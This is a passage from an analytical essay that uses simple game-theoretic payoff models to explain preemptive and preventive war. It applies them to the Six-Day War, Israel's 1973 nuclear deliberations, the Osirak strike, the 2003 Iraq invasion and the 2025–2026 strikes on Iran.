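| Medium | 4 | −2 | −12 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Extremely destructive | −98 | −99 | −100 | 108 | 1 | Yes |

Moving from light to medium weapons makes an unprovoked attack less attractive, which would strengthen peace if both sides knew exactly how much such an attack would gain them. But it also makes being attacked first much worse, and fear of that outweighs the deterrent effect. Extremely destructive weapons restore peace because striking first hardly helps. They would not do so if a first strike could destroy most of the rival's weapons, which is the situation that creates use-it-or-lose-it pressure between nuclear states.

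Chassang and Padro i Miquel also find that a large imbalance in strength can make peace more stable, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side would gain little by launching one. This requires the weaker side to be strong enough that conquering it is unattractive.

### The Six-Day War

In mid-May 1967, after a false Soviet report that Israel was massing troops against Syria, Egypt moved its army into Sinai and told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave. Israel called up its reserves. On 22 May Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that Egypt was closing the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Israel had said since 1957 that such a closure would entitle it to use force in self-defense. Jordan signed a defense pact with Egypt on 30 May, and Israel attacked on 5 June.

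Israel's plan depended on catching Egypt's aircraft on the ground and would have worked far less well if they had already taken off. Israel sent almost all its combat aircraft on the opening raids and kept only about a dozen to defend the country. By that evening Egypt had lost roughly 300 aircraft, most of its air force.

Israel's first-strike advantage in 1967 may have been smaller than it looks, because American intelligence analysts thought Israel would win whoever struck first. In late May they estimated that Israel would control the air over Sinai within about a day if it struck first, and within two or three days if Egypt did. If they were right, striking first mainly let Israel win faster and with fewer losses. That would narrow the bargaining range without creating the gunslingers' problem. Israeli commanders were more worried about the danger of waiting and pressed the cabinet to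 act.

The Israeli cabinet's behavior also counts against the idea that attacking was its best choice no matter what Egypt did. In late May it split evenly over going to war, then waited while its diplomats looked for another way to reopen the straits. The same Egyptian airfields had been nearby for years, and Israel had not attacked them.

Whether Israel's leaders expected an Egyptian attack is still disputed. Yitzhak Rabin, the army's chief of staff during the war, told *Le Monde* in 1968 that he did not think Nasser had wanted war. He said the two divisions Egypt sent into Sinai on 14 May were too few for an offensive. Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian deployment did not prove Nasser was about to attack and that Israel had decided to attack him. Nasser had said Egypt would not fire first, and his vice president was due in Washington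 for talks on 7 June.

But Egypt had around 100,000 troops in Sinai by June, far more than the force Rabin was describing. Nasser declared on 26 May that if war came, the aim would be to destroy Israel. Egyptian accounts also describe an air offensive planned for late May, which Nasser called off. Begin still called the war one of self-defense.

In the fear-threshold game with the payoffs used above, a 12 percent chance of an attack would have been enough for Israel's leaders to strike first. Begin's remark is compatible with that. But the model is hard to refute, because almost any suspicion can justify a strike if being attacked first would be bad enough.

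Israel also had reasons to attack even if no Egyptian strike was imminent. Most of its army were reservists, and the economy could not spare them for long. Egypt could keep its regular troops in Sinai at less cost, so waiting favored Egypt. This resembles Powell's argument that a state may fight because deterring an attack indefinitely costs too much. Accepting the closure of the straits might also have encouraged further demands. The evidence fits a mixture of preemptive and preventive motives better than either motive alone.

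Egypt's decision to wait is harder to explain with the simple game. On 2 June Nasser told his commanders to expect an Israeli attack within days, but he refused to let them strike first. He feared that if Egypt started the war, it would lose Soviet support and might have to face the United States as well. Suppose these political consequences reduce the value of striking by 10, whatever the rival does. The chance of attack needed to justify a first strike then rises from 12 percent to about 71 percent. If they reduce it by more than 15, waiting is better even when an attack is certain. Nasser may have judged the politics correctly, but he badly underestimated how much damage an Israeli first strike would do to his air force.

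## How does a threat to its survival change what a state will risk?

A government that fears for its state's survival may attack on weaker evidence than before, or it may become more cautious. The effect depends on which choice seems to put survival at risk. In the game applied to Israel and Egypt in 1967, a state that waited while its rival attacked got −20, and a 12 percent chance of attack was enough to justify striking first. Suppose a surprise attack would now destroy the state, so that this payoff falls to −200 and everything else stays the same. If q is the chance that the rival will attack,

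waiting is worth 10(1 − q) − 200q = 10 − 210q, and

attacking is still worth 8(1 − q) − 5q = 8 − 13q.

Attacking is better once q, the probability that the rival will attack, exceeds 2/197, or about 1 percent, so even a government that is 98 percent sure its rival will keep the peace should strike.

Now suppose the rival can retaliate so heavily that attacking also brings −200, whatever the rival had planned. Waiting is worth 10 − 210q, which falls to −200 only if an attack is certain, so attacking is never better than waiting. A war could destroy the state in both versions, but striking early could save it only in the first.

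Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He pointed out in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) that a state may also strike because peace has become worse, for example because it is losing a limited war or facing uprisings at home. If the value of peace in the game falls from 10 to 7, attacking a peaceful rival, which is worth 8, becomes the state's better choice even if it has no fear of being attacked.

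### How much risk is better than giving in?

In many crises a state can also submit to its rival's demands. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, describes a victim who can resist or comply and a threatener who can accept the outcome or punish the victim. Suppose resistance brings disaster with probability r and otherwise succeeds. It is then worth

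(1 − r) × win + r × disaster.

The victim's critical risk, r*, is the highest chance of disaster it will accept before it prefers to back down. At that point resisting and submitting are worth the same, so

r* = (win − submit)/(win − disaster).

Ellsberg's 1960 paper used "critical risk" for the threshold between waiting and striking, but here it means the threshold between resisting and submitting.

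Suppose winning is worth 10, submission −20 and disaster −1,000. The critical risk, the highest chance of disaster the state will accept rather than submit, is 30/1,010, or about 3 percent. If submission means losing the state and is worth −500, the critical risk rises to 510/1,010, or about 50 percent. But if disaster is also ten times worse, at −10,000, the critical risk falls to about 5 percent. A threat to survival makes a state accept more risk only if submission becomes worse relative to disaster. If the two are equally bad, the state loses nothing by resisting.

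A state making a threat can therefore make resistance more likely by demanding too much. Its victim might give in at a 4 percent risk if the terms left it independent, but not if they ended its independence. The danger is greatest when both sides think submission means destruction. In brinkmanship, where each side tries to coerce the other by raising a shared risk of disaster, neither side would back down in that case until the risk was near 50 percent.

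Submission can also look worse because more demands may follow. Fearon suggests that a small state or group may fight a war it expects to lose to show that it is hard to subjugate. He gives Finland and the Chechens as examples.

The formula is much harder to apply than to calculate, because nobody can observe what submission is worth to a government, and resistance often ends somewhere between victory and disaster. Ellsberg thought that successful blackmail was an art because the payoffs and risks were subjective. After the American failure in Vietnam, Ellsberg (1970) argued in *Coercive Diplomacy in the Light of Vietnam* that officials had shared some of the models' unrealistic assumptions, and that this helped explain why they adopted such an unpromising policy. He now considered the relevance of this kind of analysis to other real crises "limited and suspect".

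### When losing once means losing forever

Elimination also ends the repeated dealings that make cooperation possible, as in Fearon's example of the gunslingers. Suppose two states split a territory equally, so that each gets 0.5 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 0.95 times this year's. Lasting peace is worth 10 to each. If one attacks and the other survives to fight back, the attacker might get 0.8 for a year and then only 0.2 a year from a ruined territory. Attacking would then be worth only 4.6, so the state keeps the peace.

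If the attack eliminates the other state, the attacker keeps 0.8 every year, which is worth 16. More patience does not make peace worth more than eliminating the rival. If each year's payoff is weighted at 0.99 of the previous year's, peace is worth 50 and eliminating the rival is worth 80.

Few attacks are that decisive. In this example, an attack needs more than a 62.5 percent chance of success if failure would leave the attacker with nothing. Even a very successful first strike can leave the victim able to respond. Egypt lost most of its air force in a day in 1967 but attacked Israel six years later.

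Fear of elimination can also make states more cautious, as Fearon points out about wars that end in total victory or total defeat. Suppose a government values a share of territory by its square root, so losing its last land matters far more to it than gaining the same amount. A limited war with even odds of leaving it with 0.4 or 0.6 of the territory is as good as a certain share of 0.495. An all-or-nothing war with even odds is only as good as a certain 0.25. Two such governments would both prefer any share between 0.25 and 0.75 to an all-or-nothing war, even if fighting destroyed none of the territory.

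Japan's decision in 1941 to fight the much stronger United States is hard to reconcile with this argument. A government focused on survival would fight such a war only if it thought peace on American terms was nearly as dangerous.

### Leaders with little left to lose

Fearon compares a leader who enjoys such risks to a compulsive gambler who keeps betting until he loses the state and the regime. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, though Hitler may have been. But a leader who dislikes risk may still gamble if he expects to lose power anyway. George Downs and David Rocke analyzed this conflict between a leader's interests and his country's in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994).

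Suppose a settlement would leave the state with 30 percent of the disputed territory, and voters or rivals would then remove the leader. If he fights on, there is a 20 percent chance that the state ends up with 90 percent of the territory and an 80 percent chance that it ends up with none. Fighting would therefore leave the state with 18 percent on average, so it should settle. But the leader fights because that gives him a 20 percent chance of staying in office, and settling gives him none.

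In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argues that what happens to leaders after they lose office also matters. A democratic leader who loses a war usually returns to private life. A harsh dictator can often suppress his opponents after a modest defeat. Leaders of regimes between these extremes may face exile, prison or death even after a small defeat, so a larger defeat adds little to their punishment.

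Goemans applies this to Germany in the First World War, whose leaders expanded their war aims as their prospects worsened. In January 1917 they approved unrestricted submarine warfare, although they knew it would probably bring the United States into the war. The decision looks like a gamble for resurrection, but the German navy had also promised that submarines would force Britain to seek peace within about five months, and leaders who believed this might have made the same decision without fearing for their own positions. The theory is better at explaining why leaders prolong failing wars than why they start them, since a leader may not yet be in such danger before a war.

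### Do losses make leaders take risks?

People may take more risks to avoid a loss even when their jobs and lives are safe. In one experiment in *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. Eighty percent chose the certain gain. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent chose the gamble over the certain loss, even though the gamble's average loss was higher, at 3,200. If leaders behave similarly, a government that sees itself as losing will take risks it would refuse if satisfied.

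Whether people see their situation as a loss depends on what they compare it with. By 1973 Egypt had been without Sinai for six years, but its president, Anwar Sadat, still compared Egypt's position with the one before 1967. He decided to go to war even though he expected a military defeat. According to *The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), he hoped the war would be like the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, a military defeat that brought political victory.

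Prospect theory fits Sadat's willingness to attack, but his plan was fairly cautious. He wanted a limited war that would restore Egypt's prestige and force Israel and the United States to negotiate. A leader who weighed losses no more heavily than gains could have chosen the same war if he thought diplomacy would get no further. Without separate evidence of where leaders draw the line between gains and losses, researchers can fit the theory to almost any decision after the fact.

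### Why a threat may look existential

Leaders act on what they believe an enemy intends, and they can often see its army much more clearly than its aims. The troops that could take a border province might also be able to take the capital. A sudden defeat makes the worst interpretation of the enemy's aims more believable, especially if it discredits earlier intelligence.

Slantchev points out in *Military Threats* that new intelligence can push a leader past his threshold for striking first without changing how much he cares about survival or anything else. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from an attack alone whether a government came to fear a worse outcome or came to think that one it already feared was more likely.

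Leaders also have reasons to exaggerate threats to their state's survival. If a rival believes that a state would lose 500 by submitting, rather than 20, the state appears willing to accept a 50 percent risk of disaster instead of 3 percent. A government may also exaggerate to get help from an ally or to raise military spending at home. In 1950 an American planning paper, NSC-68, warned that the survival of the United States and of civilization was at stake in the conflict with the Soviet Union. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state at the time, wrote in his memoir *Present at the Creation* (1969) that officials may have made their points "clearer than truth". He still thought the Soviet threat was serious, so leaders can exaggerate a threat that they sincerely fear.

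A leader who exaggerates a threat may also make it harder for himself to back down. Once he has told the public that a concession would end the state, conceding really is worse for him, and his own critical risk rises.

What a government calls a threat to its existence can affect when it would use nuclear weapons, as Russia's doctrine shows. The 2020 *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence* allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons after a conventional attack if "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". Other conditions covered ballistic missile launches, weapons of mass destruction and attacks on Russia's ability to retaliate. The November 2024 version replaced the first condition with a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus that creates a "critical threat to their sovereignty and/or territorial integrity".

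A state can lose a province and continue to exist, so the new condition covers more situations. Russia also claims several Ukrainian regions as its own, which makes the boundary less clear. But the change is only partial, because the 2020 document already listed sovereignty and territorial integrity among the things nuclear deterrence protects, and in both versions the president decides whether to use the weapons.

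The wording of Russia's new doctrine is, on its own, a poor guide to what Russia will do. Russia wanted to discourage Western help for Ukraine, so it had a reason to make its nuclear threshold sound low. Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region when the doctrine took effect and for months afterwards, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Its leaders may have considered the threat less than "critical" because they expected to retake the land with conventional forces.

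### Israel in October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. Within a day they had gained ground on both fronts and beaten back the first Israeli counterattacks. Israel almost certainly had a small number of nuclear weapons by then, though it has never officially confirmed this.

The fear among Israel's leaders is well documented. Cohen (2013), in *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War*, describes the official minutes of a meeting in Prime Minister Golda Meir's office on the afternoon of 7 October. Defense Minister Moshe Dayan, who had been confident enough the previous morning to oppose calling up all the reserves, told his colleagues that the Arabs meant "to conquer Israel, to eliminate the Jews". Meir saw no reason why the attackers would stop, and Deputy Prime Minister Yigal Allon agreed with Dayan.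 They were wrong about Egypt, whose war aims were limited.

The minutes end at 4:20 p.m. and contain nothing about nuclear weapons. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to the minister Yisrael Galili, gave an account of what happened next in a 2008 interview with Cohen. He said that after most of the staff had left, Dayan asked Meir to let the head of the nuclear program begin preparing a demonstration, which would save half a day if Israel needed one. By his account, Galili and Allon objected, and Meir refused.

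Cohen calls this eyewitness testimony, but Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, points out that Azaryahu was not in the room and heard the story from Galili afterwards. Azaryahu was 90 when he gave the interview, and the minutes contradict some of his details. Cohen himself worked out the date of 7 October and had earlier placed the meeting on 9 October. The date matters because a major Israeli counterattack failed on 8 October. If the meeting took place on the 7th, Dayan made his proposal before that failure.

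A separate account by General Haim Bar-Lev supports both the earlier date and the claim that Dayan raised the nuclear option. He wrote that Meir told him about Dayan's despair that Sunday, 7 October. In Bar-Lev's version, Dayan wanted to use "non-conventional means" as a last resort if a retreat failed, which goes further than a demonstration.

Other accounts are much more dramatic. Time reported in 1976 that Meir had allowed Dayan to activate 13 bombs. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 1991 that Israel armed its nuclear weapons and used this to blackmail the United States into sending military supplies. Colby and Cohen's team searched American archives and interviewed officials but found no basis for the blackmail story. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, also denied it. Even so, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Yom Kippur War* (2022) presents a high alert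 of Israel's nuclear aircraft and missiles as fact.

The more serious dispute is over whether Israel quietly prepared its missiles. William Quandt, who worked on the Middle East for the US National Security Council, recalled an intelligence report from between 7 and 9 October that Israel had raised the readiness of its Jericho missiles. He assumed this involved nuclear warheads because the missiles were too inaccurate to make much sense with conventional ones. Colby and colleagues find him reliable and think Israel probably took some precautions without meaning to send a signal. They think Dayan may have acted on his own. But they found no copy of the report, and the defense secretary at the time did not remember it.

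Raz thinks Quandt probably confused the dates. On 17 October, after Soviet Scud missiles appeared in Egypt, Israel's chief of staff ordered a Jericho battery into the open so that Soviet satellites would see it. Raz also disputes that Quandt's story has stayed the same. Cohen adds that the Jerichos were apparently not yet fully ready for a nuclear role in 1973. Quandt's memory is therefore some evidence of activity around the missiles, but much weaker evidence of a nuclear alert.

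Colby and colleagues conclude from the episode that a state can prepare nuclear forces in a crisis without others seeing this as escalation. If Raz is right, there was no early alert for anyone to see, so the case cannot support that conclusion. The war also leaves open whether Israel's weapons deterred its enemies. Azaryahu thought they had failed, since the Arab states attacked anyway. Colby and colleagues think the weapons' existence probably helped limit what those states tried to achieve.

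If Azaryahu's account is broadly right, leaders who all feared for Israel's survival still disagreed about how much to risk. Prospect theory might explain Dayan's proposal, but Meir faced the same losses and rejected it. According to Azaryahu, Galili and Allon told her that Israel could win with the forces it had. Dayan had much less confidence in those forces, so he had more reason to think Israel would soon need something else.

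## When is it rational to act before a threat is certain?

Israel's leaders in 1973 knew that they were under attack, but a government that suspects a rival of secretly building nuclear weapons does not know whether the danger exists. If it waits to find out, it may learn too late to act.

Suppose a strike on a rival's weapons program would do a government 20 units of harm through casualties, retaliation and diplomatic damage, while a rival that succeeded in arming would do it 100 units of harm. The government believes there is a 30 percent chance that the rival is arming, and for now a strike always works. The expected harm is 20 from striking and 0.3 × 100 = 30 from never acting, so striking is better. It remains better as long as the chance that the rival is arming is above 20 percent.

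If governments act on such odds and their estimates are accurate, 70 percent of their strikes will hit a state that was not arming. These governments will not have reasoned badly, but the calculation counts only the attacker's losses. If the attacker also counted the harm to an innocent target as a loss of 15, its expected loss from striking would be 20 + 0.7 × 15 = 30.5, slightly more than from never acting. Most international lawyers also reject strikes against a threat that is not imminent, however likely it is.

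### Waiting for proof

The government can also wait and strike only if it gets proof. If the rival is not arming, waiting costs nothing. If it is, let w be the probability that a strike is still possible once the proof arrives. The government then pays 20 with probability w and 100 with probability 1 − w, so waiting costs

0.3 × [20w + 100(1 − w)] = 0.3(100 − 80w).

The expected loss from waiting is less than 20, the loss from striking now, when w exceeds about 0.42. If w is 0.9, the expected loss from waiting is 8.4. If w is 0.2, it is 25.2 and the government should strike now. The suspicion needed to justify an immediate strike rises with w, from 20 percent when w is zero to 33 percent when w is 0.5 and 71 percent when w is 0.9.

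When leaders speak of a closing window, they mean that w is falling. Suppose the government has a 70 percent chance of getting proof in time, and a 60 percent chance that the target would still be within reach by then. Then w is 0.42, and the government is almost indifferent between striking and waiting. Now the rival starts moving its equipment under a mountain, perhaps only because it fears an attack, and the 60 percent falls to 30. This lowers w to 0.21 and brings the expected loss from waiting to about 25, so the government strikes, although it has learned nothing new about whether the rival is arming. A secret site also lowers w, because it makes timely proof less likely.

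A finished shelter can discourage a strike. If a strike today had only a 60 percent chance of stopping the program, the expected loss from striking would be 20 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 32, compared with 30 from never acting. The dangerous period is therefore while the rival is still building the shelter.

Leaders who want a strike have a reason to make w sound low. In early 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" as it moved uranium enrichment into Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Israel did not attack that year, and by June 2025 Fordow may well have been beyond its reach. But its ally, the United States, could still hit the plant, and did so that month with much heavier bombs than Israel had.

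### When the rival decides whether to arm

So far the 30 percent chance has been fixed, but the rival decides whether to arm based on what it expects the other side to do. In Powell's model of preventive war, both sides know that a shift in power is coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its adversary can see those investments, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making them, and there is no war.

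A simplified version of their game shows why. The attacker's losses are the same as before. The rival gives up 10 to arm and gains 40 if it succeeds. An attack would ruin the rival's program and do another 40 in damage. If the attacker can see the rival arming, it will strike, because it loses 20 by striking and 100 by letting the rival arm. The rival would then lose 50 in total, so it does not arm, and the attacker has no reason to strike.

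If the attacker cannot see whether the rival has armed, the only equilibrium is one in which both sides choose at random. If the attacker never struck, the rival would gain 30 by arming. If the rival always armed, the attacker would always strike, and the rival would then do better not to arm. In equilibrium, the rival arms with probability 0.2, which gives the attacker the same expected payoff from striking as from holding back. The attacker strikes with probability 0.75, so a rival that arms has a one-in-four chance of gaining 40, which just covers the cost of arming. The chance that the attacker starts a war and the rival has not armed is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 percent.

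More effective weapons make these mistaken wars more likely. Suppose the weapons are twice as effective, so that the rival gains 80 from them and the attacker loses 200. The attacker now has reason to strike if it sees just a 10 percent chance that the rival is arming. The rival also has more to gain from arming, so the chance of attack must rise to 87.5 percent to offset that gain. The rival arms half as often as before, but the chance of a mistaken war rises to about 79 percent.

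These figures are so high because the attacker has no evidence at all. Suppose instead that it strikes only on proof and has a probability e of getting proof in time. Arming is then worth

40(1 − e) − 40e − 10 = 30 − 80e

to the rival. This is negative once e exceeds 37.5 percent, so the rival does not arm and the attacker can safely wait. Monitoring does not have to be perfect to keep the peace, but the attacker does have to hold back when it finds nothing. If it attacks anyway, the rival gains little by staying unarmed.

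### Why an innocent state may fail to prove its innocence

Inspections are more informative than a state's own denials, but how informative depends on how likely inspectors are to find a program that exists. If they would find one half the time, a search that finds nothing lowers a 30 percent suspicion to 0.15/0.85, or about 18 percent, just below the 20 percent threshold at which striking becomes better than never acting. If they would find one only a fifth of the time, the suspicion falls only to about 26 percent. An attacker that starts out 70 percent sure is still about 54 percent sure after the better inspection.

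Innocent states may also have reasons to obstruct inspections. Inspectors looking for nuclear work can learn where a country keeps its missiles or its leaders, which is useful to anyone planning an attack. A weak state may want a neighbor to think it has weapons that it no longer has. It may have destroyed old weapons without keeping records, or lied before.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq said the reactor was for peaceful research. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited the site, and French technicians worked there. Israel's government said the reactor would start operating within months and that bombing it after that would spread radioactivity over Baghdad. In the calculation, w was about to fall close to zero.

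Israel had some grounds for suspicion, since Iraq had large oil reserves and had asked for a reactor well suited to making plutonium, which can be used in bombs. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no full weapons program in 1981, drawing on Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). By her account, the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. It also forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, which was slower and harder. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

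Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the program grew from 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000 after the bombing. His figures may be unreliable, because several of his later claims about Iraqi weapons proved false. But after the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found a very large hidden enrichment program, much of which foreign intelligence agencies had missed.

Defenders of the strike answer that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. If Osirak had survived, Iraq might have had one by then, though it would have needed to divert material while foreign technicians and inspectors were watching. Even without the raid, Iraq might have started a secret program, since it was already at war with Iran. The raid destroyed the reactor, but war and intrusive inspections ended the program ten years later.

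Striking early is less attractive if it might lead an innocent target to build weapons in secret. Suppose a strike stops any rival that is arming, but an innocent target responds with probability g by secretly building weapons, and succeeds. The expected loss from a strike is then 20 + 70g, so striking is no better than never acting once g reaches one in seven. Not every target reacts as Iraq did. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and there is no good public evidence that Syria built another.

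### Iraq in 2003

Iraq's secret nuclear program in the 1980s made the country harder to believe later, when it was telling the truth. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the main Iraqi nuclear site before 1991 without discovering the secret work. When inspectors returned in November 2002 after a four-year absence and found nothing, American officials could reply that inspectors had also found nothing in the 1980s.

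In October 2002, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They thought Iraq could build one within a year if it bought the nuclear material abroad, but otherwise not before 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it saw no convincing evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. President George W. Bush argued that month that the United States "cannot wait for the final proof", which might come as a mushroom cloud.

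On 7 March 2003, after 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months rather than years. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, though it believed Saddam hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended.

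Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator in 2004 that when he kept weapons inspectors out, he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react. If he was being honest, he was trying to convince the United States that Iraq had no banned weapons without also convincing Iran.

Debs and Monteiro use the invasion of Iraq to illustrate their model. The uncertainty was real, but the chance to act was not disappearing quickly. Inspectors were in the country, American and British aircraft patrolled much of its airspace, and the agencies' main estimate was that Iraq needed at least four more years to build a nuclear weapon. If the chance of being able to act later, w, was 0.9, an immediate attack was rational only if suspicion was above 71 percent. Many officials probably were that certain. At 90 percent suspicion, the expected loss is 25.2 from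 waiting and 20 from striking immediately, so even a good chance to act later does not restrain a government that is nearly sure.

The United States had also set itself a deadline by assembling an invasion force that it could not easily keep in the desert indefinitely. That force had helped persuade Iraq to readmit the inspectors, so Washington worried that Iraq would stop cooperating if the troops went home.

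The political scientist David Lake disputes the rationalist reading in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010). He argues that American leaders held to their prior beliefs and failed to think through the costs of governing Iraq after the invasion. Including those costs can change the decision, because if the loss from a strike is 40 instead of 20, never acting is better at a 30 percent suspicion. Some officials had also wanted to remove Saddam for years, a motive that no inspection report could have addressed.

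### Iran in June 2025

The dispute over Iran in 2025 was about intentions more than equipment. Iran had accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. According to AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline*, Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent purity in April 2021. That is a short technical step from the 90 percent normally used in weapons. An adviser to Iran's supreme leader said in 2022 that the country could build a bomb but had not decided whether to.

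The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium by 13 June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) attributes the figure to an agency report of September 2026. By the agency's rule of thumb, that was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Estimates of the extra time needed to turn it into working weapons ranged from months to years.

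Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's governing board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations on 12 June, but the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said a few days later that it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could produce one within a year, perhaps within months. Trump said he did not care what Gabbard had told Congress and that Iran had been very close to having one.

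Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Citing Reuters, Weiss (2026) writes in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that Iran had told the IAEA on 12 June about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing started first, and they have never seen the plant.

A new plant, possibly underground, is the kind of development that lowers w. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said Iran had built underground because the United States and Israel threatened it, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Both sides may be right. Iran's digging gave Israel more reason to strike early, and the threat of an Israeli strike gave Iran more reason to dig.

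Israel also had an opportunity that had little to do with Iran's nuclear progress. Its earlier attacks had weakened Iran's air defenses and its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah, so a strike would bring Israel smaller losses than it would have for years, but those losses might soon grow. If a later strike would mean a loss of 60 instead of 20, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3(100 − 40w). The government should then wait only if w exceeds about 83 percent, twice the earlier threshold.

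### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over its nuclear program. The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel's defense minister called the attack preemptive, and Trump accused Iran of posing an imminent threat. But stopping a future bomb is a preventive aim. Trump did say he thought Iran would attack first, but Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said there was no evidence of this.

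The nuclear claim was also weak by the government's own account. In written testimony on 18 March, quoted by Hall and Schneid (2026), Gabbard said that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes. She added that cement blocked the entrances to the bombed underground sites. Speaking to senators, she described Iran as trying to recover from severe damage and still intending to rebuild (Al-Monitor, 2026). AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) notes that she left the written finding out of her spoken remarks.

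The two versions can both be true, because a state can intend to rebuild before it starts. But they support different estimates of the danger. The next day, Gabbard declined to say whether Iran had been weeks from a bomb, as Trump maintained. ABC News reported that she stood by her view that only the president could determine what counted as an imminent threat.

If her written testimony was accurate, waiting looked better than it had in 2025. Iran was less likely to be arming, and satellites had a good chance of detecting Iran digging out blocked tunnels, so w was probably high for the known sites. However, the IAEA had lost access to those sites after the 2025 attack and could not say whether Iran had a hidden one. Its inspectors had no evidence of work on a weapon, but this proved much less than ElBaradei's report had in 2003, when inspectors could go almost anywhere.

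Iran's nuclear program cannot fully explain why the United States and Israel attacked. Their leaders also wanted to destroy Iran's missiles, and both Trump and Netanyahu called on Iranians to overthrow their government. A government with those aims may attack even if it thinks its target has stopped arming. For Iran, this weakens the deterrent against arming in Debs and Monteiro's model, because staying unarmed no longer offers much protection.

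### What the attacks left behind

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a draft under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. A waiver is easy to withdraw, so Iran would have given up its main bargaining asset for relief that might not last. Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) quotes IAEA chief Grossi saying that month that inspections were "going to happen". The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships, and the inspections did not take place.

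By November Grossi could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, an Arabic report from Vienna, adds that the agency had been unable to track the enriched uranium continuously for about 18 months. The figure of 440.9 kilograms is therefore an estimate of what Iran had before the first bombing. Inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power plant, and Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is.

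Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would get no access until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. Asharq Al-Awsat also quotes him as suspecting that the agency wanted to inspect damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. Grossi replied to such complaints that inspections could resume step by step without waiting for a political settlement. Iran has also ruled out sending its uranium abroad, International Business Times reported on 9 November (*Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026).

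Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is a weaker sign that it is arming than it would have been before the attacks. If a state that is arming always refuses inspectors and a peaceful one refuses only 10 percent of the time, a refusal raises a 30 percent suspicion of arming to 81 percent. But if bombing has made even a peaceful state refuse 80 percent of the time, the suspicion rises only to 35 percent. The attacks also took away most of what inspectors could see.

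On 4 December 2026 the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for Persian Gulf oil, was still dangerous for shipping, and the American navy was blockading Iran. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. CBS's sources had said in late November that Netanyahu's government was considering resuming them. Netanyahu's office denied a separate report that he had come close to ordering an attack.

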